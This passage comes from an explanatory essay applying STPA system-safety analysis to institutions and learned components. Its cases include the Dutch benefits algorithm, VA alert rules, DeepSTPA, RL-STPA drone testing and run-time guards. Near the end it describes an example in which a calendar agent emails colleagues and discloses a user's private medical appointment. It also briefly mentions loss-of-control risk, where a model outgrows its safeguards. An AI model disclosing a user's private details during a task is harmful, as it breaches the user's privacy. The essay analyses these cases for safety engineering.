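A duty to answer objections from artists or patients would have to come from a body with authority over the company, such as a legislature or regulator. In STAMP these bodies are controllers, like the door program on the train. Legislators act through laws and budgets, regulators through standards and fines, and managers through instructions and deadlines. They get feedback from audits, incident reports and complaints. Leveson calls the whole system, from the machine up to the legislature, the safety control structure.

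Suppose a public agency pays a benefit to families and uses a learned model to choose which applications its staff should check. An illustrative control structure for it would be:

| Controller | What it controls | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament | Ministry | Laws, budgets | Ministers' answers, public inquiries |
| Ministry | Agency | Policy, targets | Annual reports, audits |
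| Data protection regulator | Agency | Investigations, orders, fines | Complaints, the agency's answers to questions |
| Courts | Ministry and agency | Rulings | Cases that people bring |
| Agency management | Project team and caseworkers | Instructions, staffing, deadlines | Error rates, reports from staff |
| Project team | Model | Choice of inputs, number of applications to select | Results of checks |
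| Model | Caseworkers' workload | Selection of applications | Results of past checks, through training |
| Caseworkers | Families' benefits | Approve, stop or reclaim | Documents, objections |

An institution must meet the same four conditions as any other controller. A regulator whose goal is to prevent discrimination must be able to order the agency to change, find out what the agency is doing, and understand how its decisions affect families. The types of unsafe control action also apply to institutions. A legislature may fail to pass a law, a ministry may set a target that rewards staff for stopping payments, a regulator may impose a fine years too late, and an agency may end an audit programme too soon.

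Feedback to institutions is usually worse than feedback to machines. A door program reads its sensors many times a second, but a parliament may hear of a problem years after it began. An agency that reports on its own conduct also has a reason to make the report look good. A court cannot look for problems itself, because it hears only the cases that people bring.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

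In the Netherlands, a branch of the tax administration grants, pays out and reclaims childcare benefit. According to Dobbe, the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many families built up large debts and had to sell their homes or cars, and there were cases of suicide.

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), the decision in which the Dutch data protection authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million, describes the software. From 2013 the benefits office used a risk-classification model, a self-learning algorithm that estimated from dozens of indicators how likely an application was to be incorrect. The model scored every application each month, and staff manually checked the 100 with the highest scores. From at least March 2016 until October 2018, one indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Combined with other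 indicators, lacking Dutch nationality made a check more likely.

The regulator judged this discriminatory. It was also unnecessary, because foreigners who live in the country lawfully can receive the benefit. The office could have used an indicator that covered Dutch citizens, EU citizens registered with a Dutch municipality, and other foreigners with a valid residence permit.

The project team could have removed the indicator at any time. The office had added it because of what staff found in earlier checks, but those findings are weak evidence if staff had already been checking foreigners more closely, as with the police patrols in districts A and B. The office did pay attention to nationality outside the model. From July 2013 it regularly searched all applicants by nationality. In 2014 it pulled the records of every Ghanaian national who had applied for a benefit since the start of 2013,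 including 6,074 who had applied for childcare benefit.

People who dealt with many families could see a pattern that a single family, knowing only its own case, could not. DutchNews.nl (2019) reports that a daycare centre in Almere realised half its parents had lost the benefit, almost all of them with foreign backgrounds. A childminding agency in Eindhoven noticed that a tax official was keeping records on parents with dual nationality, and both organisations told the regulator.

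The regulator could investigate and impose fines, but it relied partly on what the tax administration told it. According to NL Times, the regulator asked in 2017 whether the administration recorded people's second nationality and used it to select cases. The administration said it did not, but the benefits office kept dual nationalities on file until June 2020 and looked them up in fraud investigations. The question also missed the problem in the model. Because the model counted anyone with Dutch nationality as Dutch, whatever other nationality they had, a truthful answer about the model alone would also have been no.

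The regulator received its first signal in April 2017, completed its report in July 2020 and imposed the fine in November 2021, three years after the office dropped the indicator. The fine was also a weak control action because, as Andre Walter, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, pointed out, the money flows back into the government budget that funds the tax administration.

Parliament could question ministers and change the law, but it too lacked accurate feedback. An article in the AI Incident Database reports that a parliamentary inquiry found the authorities had hidden information or misled parliament. The government resigned over the affair in early 2021 (WTOP, *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list*, 2022).

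Dobbe argues that the office's process model should have included how a false accusation affects a family's finances and health. He believes analysts would then have identified the hazard naturally and written constraints against unjustified accusations, including a proper way for families to contest them. That is plausible, but nobody tested it. An office preoccupied with fraud might have left the harm to families off its list of losses, and the tax administration itself told the regulator that the benefits office had gone too far in tackling fraud.

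The regulator's decision supports a smaller role for AI systems than the central one Dobbe says they clearly played. At a constant 100 applications a month, the model would have selected 8,400 in seven years. Even if every check had ended in a false accusation, these would account for less than a third of the families accused. The model chose whom to check, while staff decided what happened next and opened other investigations without it. The affair is therefore better evidence for including institutions in an analysis than for the dangers of learned components.

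### SyRI, a separate system

Dobbe discusses the affair together with SyRI (System Risk Indication), another Dutch fraud-detection system, so a reader could easily mistake the two for the same system. The English text of the Hague District Court's judgment against SyRI, *ECLI:NL:RBDHA:2020:1878* (2020), describes a system with a different operator, data and output.

| | Risk-classification model | SyRI |
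|---|---|---|
| Who ran it | The benefits office of the tax administration | The Minister of Social Affairs and Employment, at the request of groups of public bodies |
| What it examined | Applications for childcare benefit | Linked files from several public bodies, on work, tax, housing and other matters |
| What it produced | 100 applications a month for a manual check | Reports that a person or company was worth investigating |
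| When | From 2013 | Under its own legislation from 2014, with five projects launched from 2015 |
| Ruling | Fine from the data protection authority, 2021 | Judgment of The Hague District Court, February 2020 |

The court found the use of SyRI insufficiently transparent and verifiable, and ruled that the legislation behind it violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The government did not appeal, according to Privacy First, one of the claimants.

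SyRI had better feedback for officials than for citizens. A public body that received a risk report had 20 months from the project's start to tell the minister what resulted from it. Nobody had to tell the person concerned that the report existed. People could ask, but an innocent person who did not ask could not correct the data.

The tax administration also kept a blacklist of suspected fraudsters, which, according to DutchNews.nl (2022), contained 270,000 people and led to a separate fine of €3.7 million. Being on the list raised a person's risk score in the benefits model. An analyst who drew the boundary around the model alone would have treated the list as a given.

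### Drift towards higher risk

Even a sound control structure can decay. Jens Rasmussen, a pioneer of system safety, concluded after decades of research that systems tend to move towards higher risk, and that this movement is predictable. As Dobbe recounts, Rasmussen found that defences are especially likely to wear away when pressure to save money dominates. After an accident, investigators often conclude that it was waiting to happen.

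Managers usually see a saving at once, but may not see the added risk as quickly. Suppose two caseworkers independently check every decision to stop a benefit, and each misses one wrong decision in ten. Of 1,000 wrong decisions, 10 get through. If managers remove the second check, they halve the cost of checking, and 100 get through. The extra 90 families may take a year to complain, if they complain at all. Until then, managers see lower costs and no apparent harm, so the next cut looks safe too.

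Uber's move from two operators per test car to one follows this pattern, and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 follows it in part. Kroll and colleagues note that some people at NASA and its contractors knew the rubber seals could fail in the cold. Diane Vaughan, who investigated the disaster, used the term "normalization of deviance" for how the organisations came to accept such warning signs as normal.

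Commercial pressure affected several levels of the 737 MAX's control structure. Competition pushed Boeing to fit new engines to an existing aircraft. Dobbe writes that the company bypassed certain checks on how the engines would affect the autopilot's behaviour. Kroll and colleagues write that business pressure led it to suppress many safety activities around a new subsystem. The regulators had heard Boeing's argument about the military tanker. The pilots were unaware of the differences and had a wrong mental model when the aircraft went into a nosedive. Two aircraft crashed, and the fleet was then grounded for well over a year.

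A better subsystem might have prevented both crashes, but Boeing's decisions also weakened the checks, regulatory oversight and pilot training meant to stop a bad one from causing an accident. This happened in an industry known for safety, which suggests that a regulator cannot infer a company's culture from that of its industry. Kroll et al. and Dobbe describe the case only briefly and do not establish which of these failures mattered most.

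### How organisations can detect drift

If drift is predictable, an organisation can look for early signs of it. A leading indicator is a measurement that gives warning before a loss occurs. For the benefits agency, one could be the share of stopped benefits that staff restore after an objection. If this rose from 5 to 20 per cent in a year, managers would know that caseworkers were making more mistakes, or that objections had become easier to win. Somebody would need the job of monitoring this share and the authority to act on it.

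Auditors check whether people still enforce the safety constraints and whether the assumptions behind the design still hold. Staff may behave differently when they expect an audit, and an auditor may not be independent of the organisation. Leveson therefore proposes a participatory audit, which carries no punishment and covers every level of the control structure. Dobbe would include the people the system affects.

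Investigators of accidents and near misses are tempted to settle on one cause and stop looking, which Dobbe, citing John Carroll, calls "root cause seduction." In the benefits affair, they could have settled on the nationality indicator. Removing it would have left the fraud searches, the blacklist and the rules for reclaiming money unchanged. It might not even have ended the model's bias, because a seemingly neutral feature such as a postal code can be a proxy for nationality or ethnicity, as Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains.

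Reporting systems let staff raise a problem before it causes a loss, but staff often do not use them. The form may be confusing, reports may go unanswered, or staff may fear that someone will use a report against them. An organisation can fix the form and hire people to respond, but the fear depends on how managers have treated people who spoke up before.

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and pilot, proposes a "just culture" as a remedy. The organisation handles mistakes separately from performance reviews and allows appeals. The people who judge mistakes include some who know the work, and managers do not choose these people on their own. This need not let careless people escape blame. Dobbe argues that system safety has helped organisations define individual responsibility better, and Dekker's approach still allows them to judge conduct, provided they say in advance who will judge it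 and how.

None of these measures works if the organisation carries them out only as a formality. Kroll and colleagues warn that people can come to perform risk management as an end in itself. For example, an agency could hold an audit every year and file the reports without changing anything.

### The Veterans Affairs analysis

In *System Safety for Health Information Technology Report*, Thomas, Kim and colleagues, including Leveson (2025), applied STPA to an institution still in operation, the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). They studied clinical decision support, software that uses patients' records to give clinicians alerts and recommendations. The VA's software follows about 4,000 written rules, so the case does not test STPA on learned components. But an alert system needs someone to maintain it whether people wrote its rules or a model learned them.

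The six losses include harm to patients, burnout among clinicians and an unsustainable cost of care. In the control structure, clinicians treat patients with the help of alerts. When they want a new rule, they ask a clinical council, a group of clinicians from one specialty. The council passes approved requests to the health IT team, which decides whether each rule is feasible and writes it. Oracle, the vendor, supplies about a third of the rules ready-made. Hospital administrators, regulators, insurers and standards bodies also appear as controllers, but the analysts left them out of the focus to finish within the contract period.

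The main gap was that nobody had the formal job of checking whether a rule already in use still matched clinical guidelines, helped clinicians or had unintended effects. Many groups wrongly assumed that the health IT team did this. Only three or four people managed all the rules. For four people to review every rule once a year, each would have to review about four every working day, on top of their other work.

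Feedback to this team was poor. It learned about broken rules mainly from tickets that clinicians chose to submit. Detailed logs disappeared after 30 days, and the vendor did not reliably announce updates. The team also received no findings from investigations into patient harm, even when a rule had contributed to it.

Some of the hazards could arise even when every component works as designed. Thomas, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Deeper Causes Behind Alert Fatigue in Automated Systems*, describe a clinician who orders two drugs at the same time that a patient should not combine. The software compares each new drug with the patient's existing medication but not with the other new drug, so it gives no alert. Another rule automatically updates the weight that clinicians use to calculate doses. This rule helps on hospital wards, but cancer specialists want a fixed weight for a course of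 chemotherapy, and a new weight recorded at an ordinary primary care visit could make the treatment plan inaccurate.

In one 30-day period, the software gave clinicians 10 million alerts. They overrode 85 per cent by one count and 92 per cent by another. The data do not support Thomas and colleagues' reading of these figures as the share of "nuisance" alerts, meaning alerts that are false or need no action. The 92 per cent includes messages where the clinician could only click "OK", and a few rules, several of them administrative, account for much of the 85 per cent. A clinician who is tired of alerts may also override a true one. It is better supported that nobody had the job of separating these cases, and that no controller at the VA was using this possible leading indicator.

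The 2025 report recommends a formal owner for the rules, in a role that would survive reorganisations, along with active monitoring, more staff, better coordination with the vendor, and a link between accident investigations and the rules. The analysts, who developed a hazard analysis method, also recommend hazard analysis. Many of the scenarios came from interviews, so VA staff already knew some of what the analysts found. STPA's contribution was to connect complaints about broken rules, missing logs and ignored alerts to a job that nobody had. The analysts did not measure how many patients these problems harmed or test whether their recommendations would help.

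### Where should the analysis stop?

An analyst who includes institutions will soon reach some that the client cannot control. A hospital cannot instruct a regulator, and no one at Boeing could have made its rivals slow down. Thomas and colleagues report that the VA's vendor did not consider itself responsible for managing how its rules affected particular hospitals.

The client can still change its own side of the relationship. The VA does not control Oracle, but it could require notice of updates and a hazard analysis by contract. A company can treat pressure from rivals as one of the worst-case conditions in its environment, and forbid anyone responsible for a launch date from waiving a safety check. That rule gives some protection, though the managers who made it can also abolish it.

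Sometimes the institution with authority asks for the analysis. MIT lists a 2023 study for the US Food and Drug Administration on how laboratories, hospitals and agencies exchange diagnostic data. The analysts interviewed 50 stakeholders and made twelve recommendations, including one to assign responsibility for gaps between regulators. Analysts can also examine a regulator's decisions, as in a CAST study of why a helicopter not certified for raised landing decks worked mainly offshore, under exemptions from the US aviation regulator. The CAST study's recommendations are useful only if someone with power over those exemptions accepts them.

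Power and informal influence are harder to draw. A diagram of the benefits affair could have an arrow from the tax administration to the data protection authority, labelled "answers to questions", without showing that the answer in 2017 was wrong. It would also leave out a minister's known wish to look tough on fraud if the minister never made it an instruction.

Analysts can capture some of this by asking how people really work. Thomas and colleagues recorded that a few groups of "super users" at the VA, such as the pharmacy team, informally looked after rules. Their 2026 diagram has a separate kind of arrow for communication that is neither control nor feedback. But interviews depend on people being willing to talk, and those who benefit from hidden influence have the least reason to mention it. A safer approach is to assume in step 4 that any report from an institution about itself could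 be false, and to look for an independent source, such as the daycare centre in the Dutch case.

An analyst can also draw the system boundary so widely that the results are useless. Kroll and colleagues include incentives, cultural beliefs and "political-economic forces" in their definition of an AI system. These do cause harm, but nobody can instruct them, so including them can lead to recommendations that no one can carry out, such as that society should value safety over speed.

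Dobbe keeps the usual system boundary, around what the designers can influence, and uses the safety control structure to assign responsibility for the rest. In practice, an analyst could include an institution only if they can name something it could do differently and the information it would need to do so. The Dutch data protection authority meets this test because it could have demanded the benefits office's records instead of relying on its answers. An analyst would treat public hostility to benefit fraud, which doesn't meet the test, as part of the environment that the controls have to withstand.

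A narrow boundary also has drawbacks. Thomas and colleagues found that the government did not seem to require a hazard analysis of the VA's software, but regulators were outside their focus. They recommended that someone perform or require one, without saying which body should require it.

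## What makes learned components hard to analyse, and how has the method been adapted?

When the alert software at Veterans Affairs misses a dangerous pair of drugs, an engineer can find the written rule and see why. STPA depends on this kind of access because the analyst has to trace unsafe control actions to flaws in a controller's decision rule or process model.

Learned components make hazard analysis harder, some much more than others. The sepsis alarm is a linear regression, so its developers can read the weight of each measurement. If the number of temperature readings had a large weight, a clinician who saw the list of weights could object. An image generator has no such list. Rismani and colleagues chose their three cases partly to cover this range.

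### What the analyst cannot look up

After the Tempe crash, investigators could trace the one-second delay in the Uber car's braking to code that a programmer had written. A drone that has learned to fly by trial and error has no written control algorithm to inspect. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) explain in *RL-STPA* that engineers traditionally build a control system from separate modules for perception, route planning and motor control, and verify each one independently. The drone instead has a policy, a neural network that turns sensor readings directly into commands. If it clips a tree, investigators cannot trace the mistake to a line of code or a separate module.

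A learned component also lacks a full specification of correct behaviour, because its developers supply labelled examples instead of rules. Even a perfect score on those examples does not guarantee any level of accuracy on new images, according to the US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). On ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, a 5 per cent error rate counts as excellent, but critical subsystems may need failure rates below one in a billion.

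The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one measures wrong answers per image and safety standards often measure dangerous failures per hour. Even after conversion, a large gap remains. A camera that takes ten images a second takes 36,000 an hour, so a 5 per cent error rate means 1,800 wrong answers an hour. A single wrong answer will seldom cause a crash, but wrong answers on 50 consecutive images of the same pedestrian could.

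*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) adds that an AI can operate exactly as its developers trained it and still lead to a hazard. The Mars Polar Lander's software also met its requirements, but engineers could find the faulty requirement and rewrite it. In a learned component, training examples replace many of the written requirements, and it is hard to tell which situations the examples cover. The National Academies give two reasons. Images contain so many pixels that every image is far from every other, so an image's distance from the training data is a poor indication of whether the data covers it. Many projects also reuse data collected for another purpose, so nobody decided what it should cover.

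The process model is equally hard to find. Investigators could look up how Uber's software had classified the pedestrian at each moment, but the drone's policy has no variable for "tree ahead". An analyst can write "tree ahead" in the diagram's process-model box, but cannot check whether anything in the network's weights corresponds to it.

STPA has always included human controllers, such as pilots, whose mental models an analyst can't inspect. But the analyst can interview a pilot and draw on long experience of the mistakes people make. Learned components make mistakes that an analyst would not expect from this experience. For example, the image classifier AlexNet labelled a photograph of a school bus an ostrich after a change too small for people to notice.

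### Outputs, roles and versions that change

The four types of unsafe control action work well for a command such as "brake", which a controller can give, withhold, mistime or hold for too long. They sort the output of an image generator poorly, because an image that ignores the prompt, one that demeans a group of people and one that shows sexual content all belong under "provided". Leveson and Thomas's claim that the types are complete still holds, but putting nearly every danger under the same type gives the analyst little help in thinking of others. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), which analyses a robot that assists with breast X-rays, adds "inappropriate content" to the usual list, which draws attention to the problem but does not divide it into narrower categories.

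The same tool can also be advisory in one setting and compulsory in another, so Rismani and colleagues drew two diagrams for the sepsis alarm, with two main control actions when it was optional and three when it was compulsory. They note that the hierarchy can depend on patterns of use as well as official policy, so the alarm's role can change without anyone deciding to change it.

Suppose a hospital lets physicians overrule the alarm but requires a written reason each time. After six months of busy nights, they may have stopped overruling it. An analysis that assumes the alarm is optional would still list false alarms as a danger, but it would wrongly include the physician's independent judgement as a safeguard. The analyst can guard against this by drawing both diagrams and asking the hospital to monitor how often physicians disagree with the alarm.

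Retraining can invalidate a previously correct analysis. After an ordinary software update, engineers can see which lines changed and use the links in the analysis to find what to revisit. But retraining may alter every weight in a network, and a better average score can hide worse results in some situations. A component that learns while in use is even harder to analyse, because there is no new release to prompt a review. For example, an insulin program might learn to give smaller doses to a patient who exercises every day. If she breaks her leg and stops exercising, those doses may be too small until the program adapts again.

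Repeating the whole analysis takes a lot of work. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) gives the example of a small system with five components and 20 control actions, which could produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. The example shows proportional growth, with four unsafe control actions and 16 scenarios for each control action, although the paper warns of exponential growth. A team that retrained its model every month would have to consider 320 scenarios each time.

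Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, expects that analysts can often reuse parts of the first analysis after a model is retrained. The losses and hazards should usually still apply, since they don't mention the model, but analysts would need to recheck the scenarios that depend on how the model behaves.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) proposes another response, a constraint that safeguards must always match the actual capabilities of the model in use. If the model outgrows its safeguards, the system must detect this and either strengthen them or restrict the model. Enforcing the constraint depends on measuring the model's capabilities accurately after every change.

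### DeepSTPA: development stages and network layers

Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) began *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* with a survey. They searched titles and abstracts for STPA or STAMP together with terms for machine learning and autonomous systems, and found 144 papers. They excluded papers that mentioned STPA only in passing, duplicates, and papers that did not really combine the two subjects. This left 31 papers, published between 2015 and 2023.

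Self-driving vehicles were the most common subject. All 31 papers dealt with safety, five also covered security, and two covered privacy. Seventeen papers modified STPA or combined it with another method. But only two modelled the development of a system as well as its operation, and none examined the internal workings of a component. Qi and colleagues consider both omissions serious for machine learning, because the cause of an error may lie in the data, the training or the design of the network, and observing the finished product may not reveal it.

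DeepSTPA keeps the usual steps but extends the control structure in two ways. First, it includes the stages of the model's life cycle: data preparation, training, evaluation and deployment. Developers appear as controllers at each stage, and feedback from later stages can lead them to revisit an earlier decision. Second, it treats each layer of the neural network as a component with a function, such as extracting features from an image.

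They demonstrate it on automatic emergency braking, which brakes a car when a collision is near and the driver has not reacted in time. In their version, a deep Q-network decides when to brake. This neural network estimates a Q-value for each possible action, which is the total future reward the car can expect if it takes that action now, and the car takes the action with the highest estimate. In training, a simulated car earns rewards for good driving and penalties for collisions, so the developers prepare a reward function and simulated scenarios instead of a labelled dataset.

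The enlarged control structure produced unsafe control actions of several kinds:

- A developer designs an incomplete reward function, for example by leaving out a secondary goal.
- A developer chooses wrong settings for training.
- The braking component does not provide the correct signal.
- The window that a layer moves across its input is too large, or moves too far at each step, so the layer extracts too little information.
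- The network's highest estimated Q-value differs from the true highest value.

An invented example shows why the last of these matters. The network estimates a value of 9 for gentle braking and 8 for hard braking, so the car brakes gently. But the true values are 4 and 10, and it should have braked hard.

DeepSTPA also divides the "provided" type into "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete" and "perturbed", so the analyst would classify the faulty reward function as "incomplete". These subtypes help distinguish developers' mistakes, but they would be less useful for an image generator, whose worst outputs could all be "wrong".

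Qi and colleagues compared their analysis with an earlier STPA of an emergency braking system by Sun, Li and Zio.

| Attribute | STPA | DeepSTPA |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards and causes identified | Partially | Comprehensively |
| Kinds of cause | Hardware, software | Hardware, software, machine-learning model |
| Phases covered | Operation | Development and operation |
| Time and cost | Low | High |
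| Difficulty | Low | High |

The researchers rated their own method, and their ratings do not include counts of hazards or hours. Qi and colleagues call the result unsurprising, since an analyst who models more control actions can derive more unsafe ones. The original STPA can identify developers' errors without these extra loops, although Qi and colleagues claim it cannot. Their claim is true of the diagram they used for comparison, but Jatho and colleagues treated a development team as a controller in their study of facial recognition, and two of the surveyed papers had modelled development. DeepSTPA's contribution here is a standard diagram that makes the development stages harder to forget.

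The analysis of layers is more original, but it explains less than it seems to. The analyst can find the size of the window in the design because a person chose it. DeepSTPA does not reveal what the layer learned to extract, which is stored in the weights. The causes listed for a wrong Q-value include poor generalisation to new data, too few informative rewards and a poor balance between trying new actions and repeating successful ones. These could apply to almost any deep Q-network, and the remedies, such as more varied training data, are similarly general.

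The researchers could have tested whether the window caused a particular late stop by training a second network with a smaller window and running both on the same scene, but the case includes no such experiment. DeepSTPA therefore lists possible explanations without establishing which one is correct.

### RL-STPA: finding hazards by disturbing the system

Senczyszyn and colleagues start from the difficulty that a policy has no separate control logic to draw. In reinforcement learning, training searches for a policy π that earns the highest total reward:

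π* = argmax E[ Σ γ^t r_t | π ]

Here r_t is the reward at time step t, E is the expected value, and γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The drone case study used a γ of 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away counted for about 37 per cent of its value. This one total must include everything the developers want, including safety. A policy may therefore allow a near miss with a tree if it earns enough reward elsewhere.

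RL-STPA relies on a practical observation: a policy may have to learn the whole task at once, but testers can evaluate one part of it at a time. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Define the losses, hazards and constraints, as in ordinary STPA.
2. Divide the mission into subtasks, using its phases in time, expert knowledge and groups of situations in which the network responds similarly.
3. Train the policy on the whole mission and evaluate it on each subtask.
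4. List the unsafe control actions for each subtask.
5. Disturb the sensors, motors and surroundings in simulation to see when the policy fails.
6. Turn the failures into limits on use or changes to training, retrain if necessary, and return to step 2.

In the case study, a simulated drone delivers a package in a forest. It must stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles, fly no faster than 15 metres per second and deliver within half a metre of the target. The hazards include coming too close to an obstacle, failing to reach the destination and failing to recover from an excessive manoeuvre. The researchers trained the policy for 20 million time steps and divided the mission into takeoff and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing. They report results for obstacle avoidance.

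To score this subtask alone, they used a penalty for flying too close:

penalty = −5 × (d_thresh − d) / d_thresh

In this formula, d is the distance to the obstacle and d_thresh is the minimum separation. If the minimum is 0.25 metres, the penalty is −3 at 0.10 metres from a tree and −5 on contact.

They then increased the wind.

| Wind speed (m/s) | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
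| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

With no wind but a cluster of three trees instead of one, the success rate was 90 per cent.

These figures give an operator a wind speed above which the drone should stay on the ground. Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions close to its training, with wind up to 4.5 metres per second, but their results do not support this. Even in still air with one tree, the drone completed every flight but broke the minimum separation, which is the first hazard on their list. At the proposed wind limit, one attempt in 20 failed.

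The sample is also small, at 20 flights of the baseline subtask. A drone that failed one flight in ten would still complete all 20 about 12 per cent of the time, so a perfect score is weak evidence that failures are rare.

The unsafe control actions depart from ordinary STPA. The drone sends commands to its motors, but the analysts treat "obstacle avoidance" as a single control action that the policy can fail to provide, provide needlessly, provide too late or apply too weakly. They list weak avoidance under "stopped too soon or applied too long", although Leveson and Thomas put too much or too little of a command under "provided". The misplacement does no harm here, since the hazard is still listed. But "avoided the tree too weakly" describes the flight path without explaining why the policy chose it.

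Senczyszyn and colleagues attribute the failures in wind to the policy having too little experience of disturbances. If this is right, a policy with more training in wind should avoid trees better. They added training at each wind level, with 3 million time steps per stage, and a penalty for breaking the minimum separation, but left the results for future work. Better performance would have supported the explanation without showing what had changed inside the network. They acknowledge that they can find correlations between conditions and failures, but that causal understanding of the network's decisions remains limited.

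The search for failures also cannot, in practice, cover every combination of conditions. The procedure lists sensor noise, blocked views, delayed images, slow or noisy motors, wind, fog and moving obstacles. Testing seven of these factors at five levels each would involve 78,125 combinations, or more than 1.5 million flights at 20 flights per combination. The case study varied only wind and obstacles. An analyst has to choose which combinations to test, and may miss a rare but dangerous one. The search runs entirely in simulation, so it can also miss failures that the simulator does not reproduce correctly.

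### PHASE: the people and processes around the model

In PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), Rismani and colleagues instead drew boundaries around the processes of developing and using a system, because developers control the data and the design but have little direct control over what a model learns. They developed the guideline from the sepsis, insulin and storyboarding cases, first posted it in 2024 and have since revised it.

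| Case | Kind of learning | Role of the person | Boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alarm | Linear regression | Makes the final decision | Data, model development, clinical use |
| Insulin dosing | Reinforcement learning | Receives a dose that the program chose | Program design, device in operation, patient care |
| Storyboarding | Text-to-image generation | Uses the model as a tool | Data, combination of models, artist's use |

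The lead author carried out the analyses, and the co-authors reviewed them. For the insulin case, she met regularly with two reinforcement-learning researchers over several months. For the sepsis case, she relied mainly on a published paper and a conversation with the developers. The depth of each analysis therefore depends on her access as well as the technology, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference between the cases comes from the kind of learning.

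In step 2, PHASE allows several control structures for one system, because a tool's output may be advice or a command. It also adds datasets, safety filters and learning agents to the parts an analyst can draw. In the storyboarding case, one diagram has a classifier that screens prompts, a model that makes images and a second classifier that screens the images. The product team sets the constraints on the models but gets no feedback from the second classifier. If that classifier began to block many harmless images, the team might not find out. Testing each model separately would not reveal the missing connection.

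For step 3, Rismani and colleagues kept the four types of unsafe control action but described three broader groups for AI systems. Some unsafe actions are functional, such as when an insulin pump delivers too little insulin. Others come from poor design decisions or misuse, such as when a developer sets a filter's threshold too low. The rest come from poor coordination, such as when a team receives its safety requirements after the deadline. The groups help identify who could fix a problem, but they don't sort an image model's outputs any more finely than the original types do.

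The main change in step 4 is a new group of loss scenarios, in which a model's capabilities change through retraining, updates or wider use and outpace the safeguards. Rismani and colleagues call this group unique to AI and say that traditional STPA usually assumes fixed capabilities. This overstates the difference, because Leveson's account of drift already covers systems that change after the analysis, though retraining makes the problem more frequent and harder to see.

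The evidence for this group is also thinner than for the others. Rismani and colleagues report seeing it across the cases, but the sepsis model was in shadow mode and the insulin program was still in research. The closest example in their summaries is a team that reuses old filter thresholds in a product with a different purpose. The safeguard doesn't match its new use, but this can happen without any change to the model.

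PHASE aims to explain less about the inside of a model than DeepSTPA does. If the sepsis alarm contributes to a wrong diagnosis, the analyst can follow the control structure to three possible sources: a gap in the training data, a poorly trained model, or a clinician who misunderstood the alarm. The diagram shows which teams to ask, but someone must still examine the data, the model and the clinician's decision to find out which source was responsible. This may be fairly easy for a linear model, but with an image generator the team may learn who set the filter threshold without learning why the model drew a harmful image.

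### Treating the model as unreliable

An engineer who cannot explain a model's errors may still be able to stop them from causing harm. Under run-time assurance, a simpler program checks each command from the learned controller and replaces any that would break a safety constraint. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) applies STPA to this arrangement for flight tests of a neural-network controller on a full-scale aircraft. The analysis produced safety requirements for the simpler program and included common-cause scenarios, in which one fault can affect several parts. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) extends the same idea to technical and human safeguards around a model.

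The delivery drone shows what a guard needs to know. Suppose it can slow down by 10 metres per second every second, and takes 0.1 seconds to start. To stop 0.25 metres short of a tree from a speed of v, the guard has to begin braking at a distance of:

d = v² / 20 + 0.1v + 0.25

At the drone's top speed of 15 metres per second, that is 13 metres. In dense forest, where the drone might detect a tree only 3 metres ahead, the guard would have to limit its speed to about 6.5 metres per second. The rule works even if the engineer does not know why the policy flew towards the tree.

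Senczyszyn and colleagues object that such guards work for known hazards but are less effective against behaviour that nobody anticipated. This is true when the hazard itself is unanticipated. For example, a guard that measures the distance to trees will not prevent the drone from dropping its package on a walker. But unanticipated behaviour is less of a problem if it leads to a known hazard, since the guard checks the distance regardless of what caused the policy's action. Step 1 of STPA is therefore especially valuable for learned components, because the engineer can list hazards without understanding the network.

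The guard has its own process model, which can be wrong. The braking formula assumes still air, so a strong tailwind would push the drone further than 13 metres. A guard can also cause a hazard by intervening. Stopping the drone suddenly in front of another aircraft satisfies one constraint but violates another. Engineers can analyse these dangers with ordinary STPA because a person wrote the guard's rules.

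A guard like this works only where something simpler than the model can check the constraint. A laser sensor can measure the distance to a tree without recognising it as a tree. But a braking system that must tell a pedestrian from a plastic bag may need a second learned component, which could make the same mistake as the first. The National Academies conclude that safety-critical systems will have to make decisions despite substantial uncertainty about what they perceive. A car can, for example, slow down and leave more space around an unfamiliar object, but it must first detect that the object is unfamiliar, which is difficult for current learned components.

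In the storyboarding product, the guards are also learned classifiers, so an analyst who asks why one missed a harmful image faces the same difficulties again. The sepsis alarm has no quick, simple test that could override it, since blood cultures are too slow. Instead, a clinician provides the check outside the model by examining the infant, and alarm fatigue can weaken that check.

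## How does the analysis work for language models and AI agents?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a calendar, an email account or a program that runs code. It works in a loop. The model writes a plan and calls a tool, the surrounding software adds the result to the model's input, and the model produces the next step.

In an STPA, each tool call is a control action. Some agents are easier to guard than an image generator or a sepsis alarm, because a tool call is a structured command that a simple program can inspect before it takes effect. But whether a call is safe depends on what the user has asked for, and the developer of a general-purpose agent cannot anticipate every request.

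### From hazards to rules that a program can check

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, use the example of an agent that resolves clashes in an office calendar. It has three tools, which list events, change an event and send an email. A user adds an appointment at noon the next day for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a work meeting with Bob. The agent offers to move the meeting to 3 p.m., and the user agrees. The agent then emails colleagues about the change and discloses details of the appointment.

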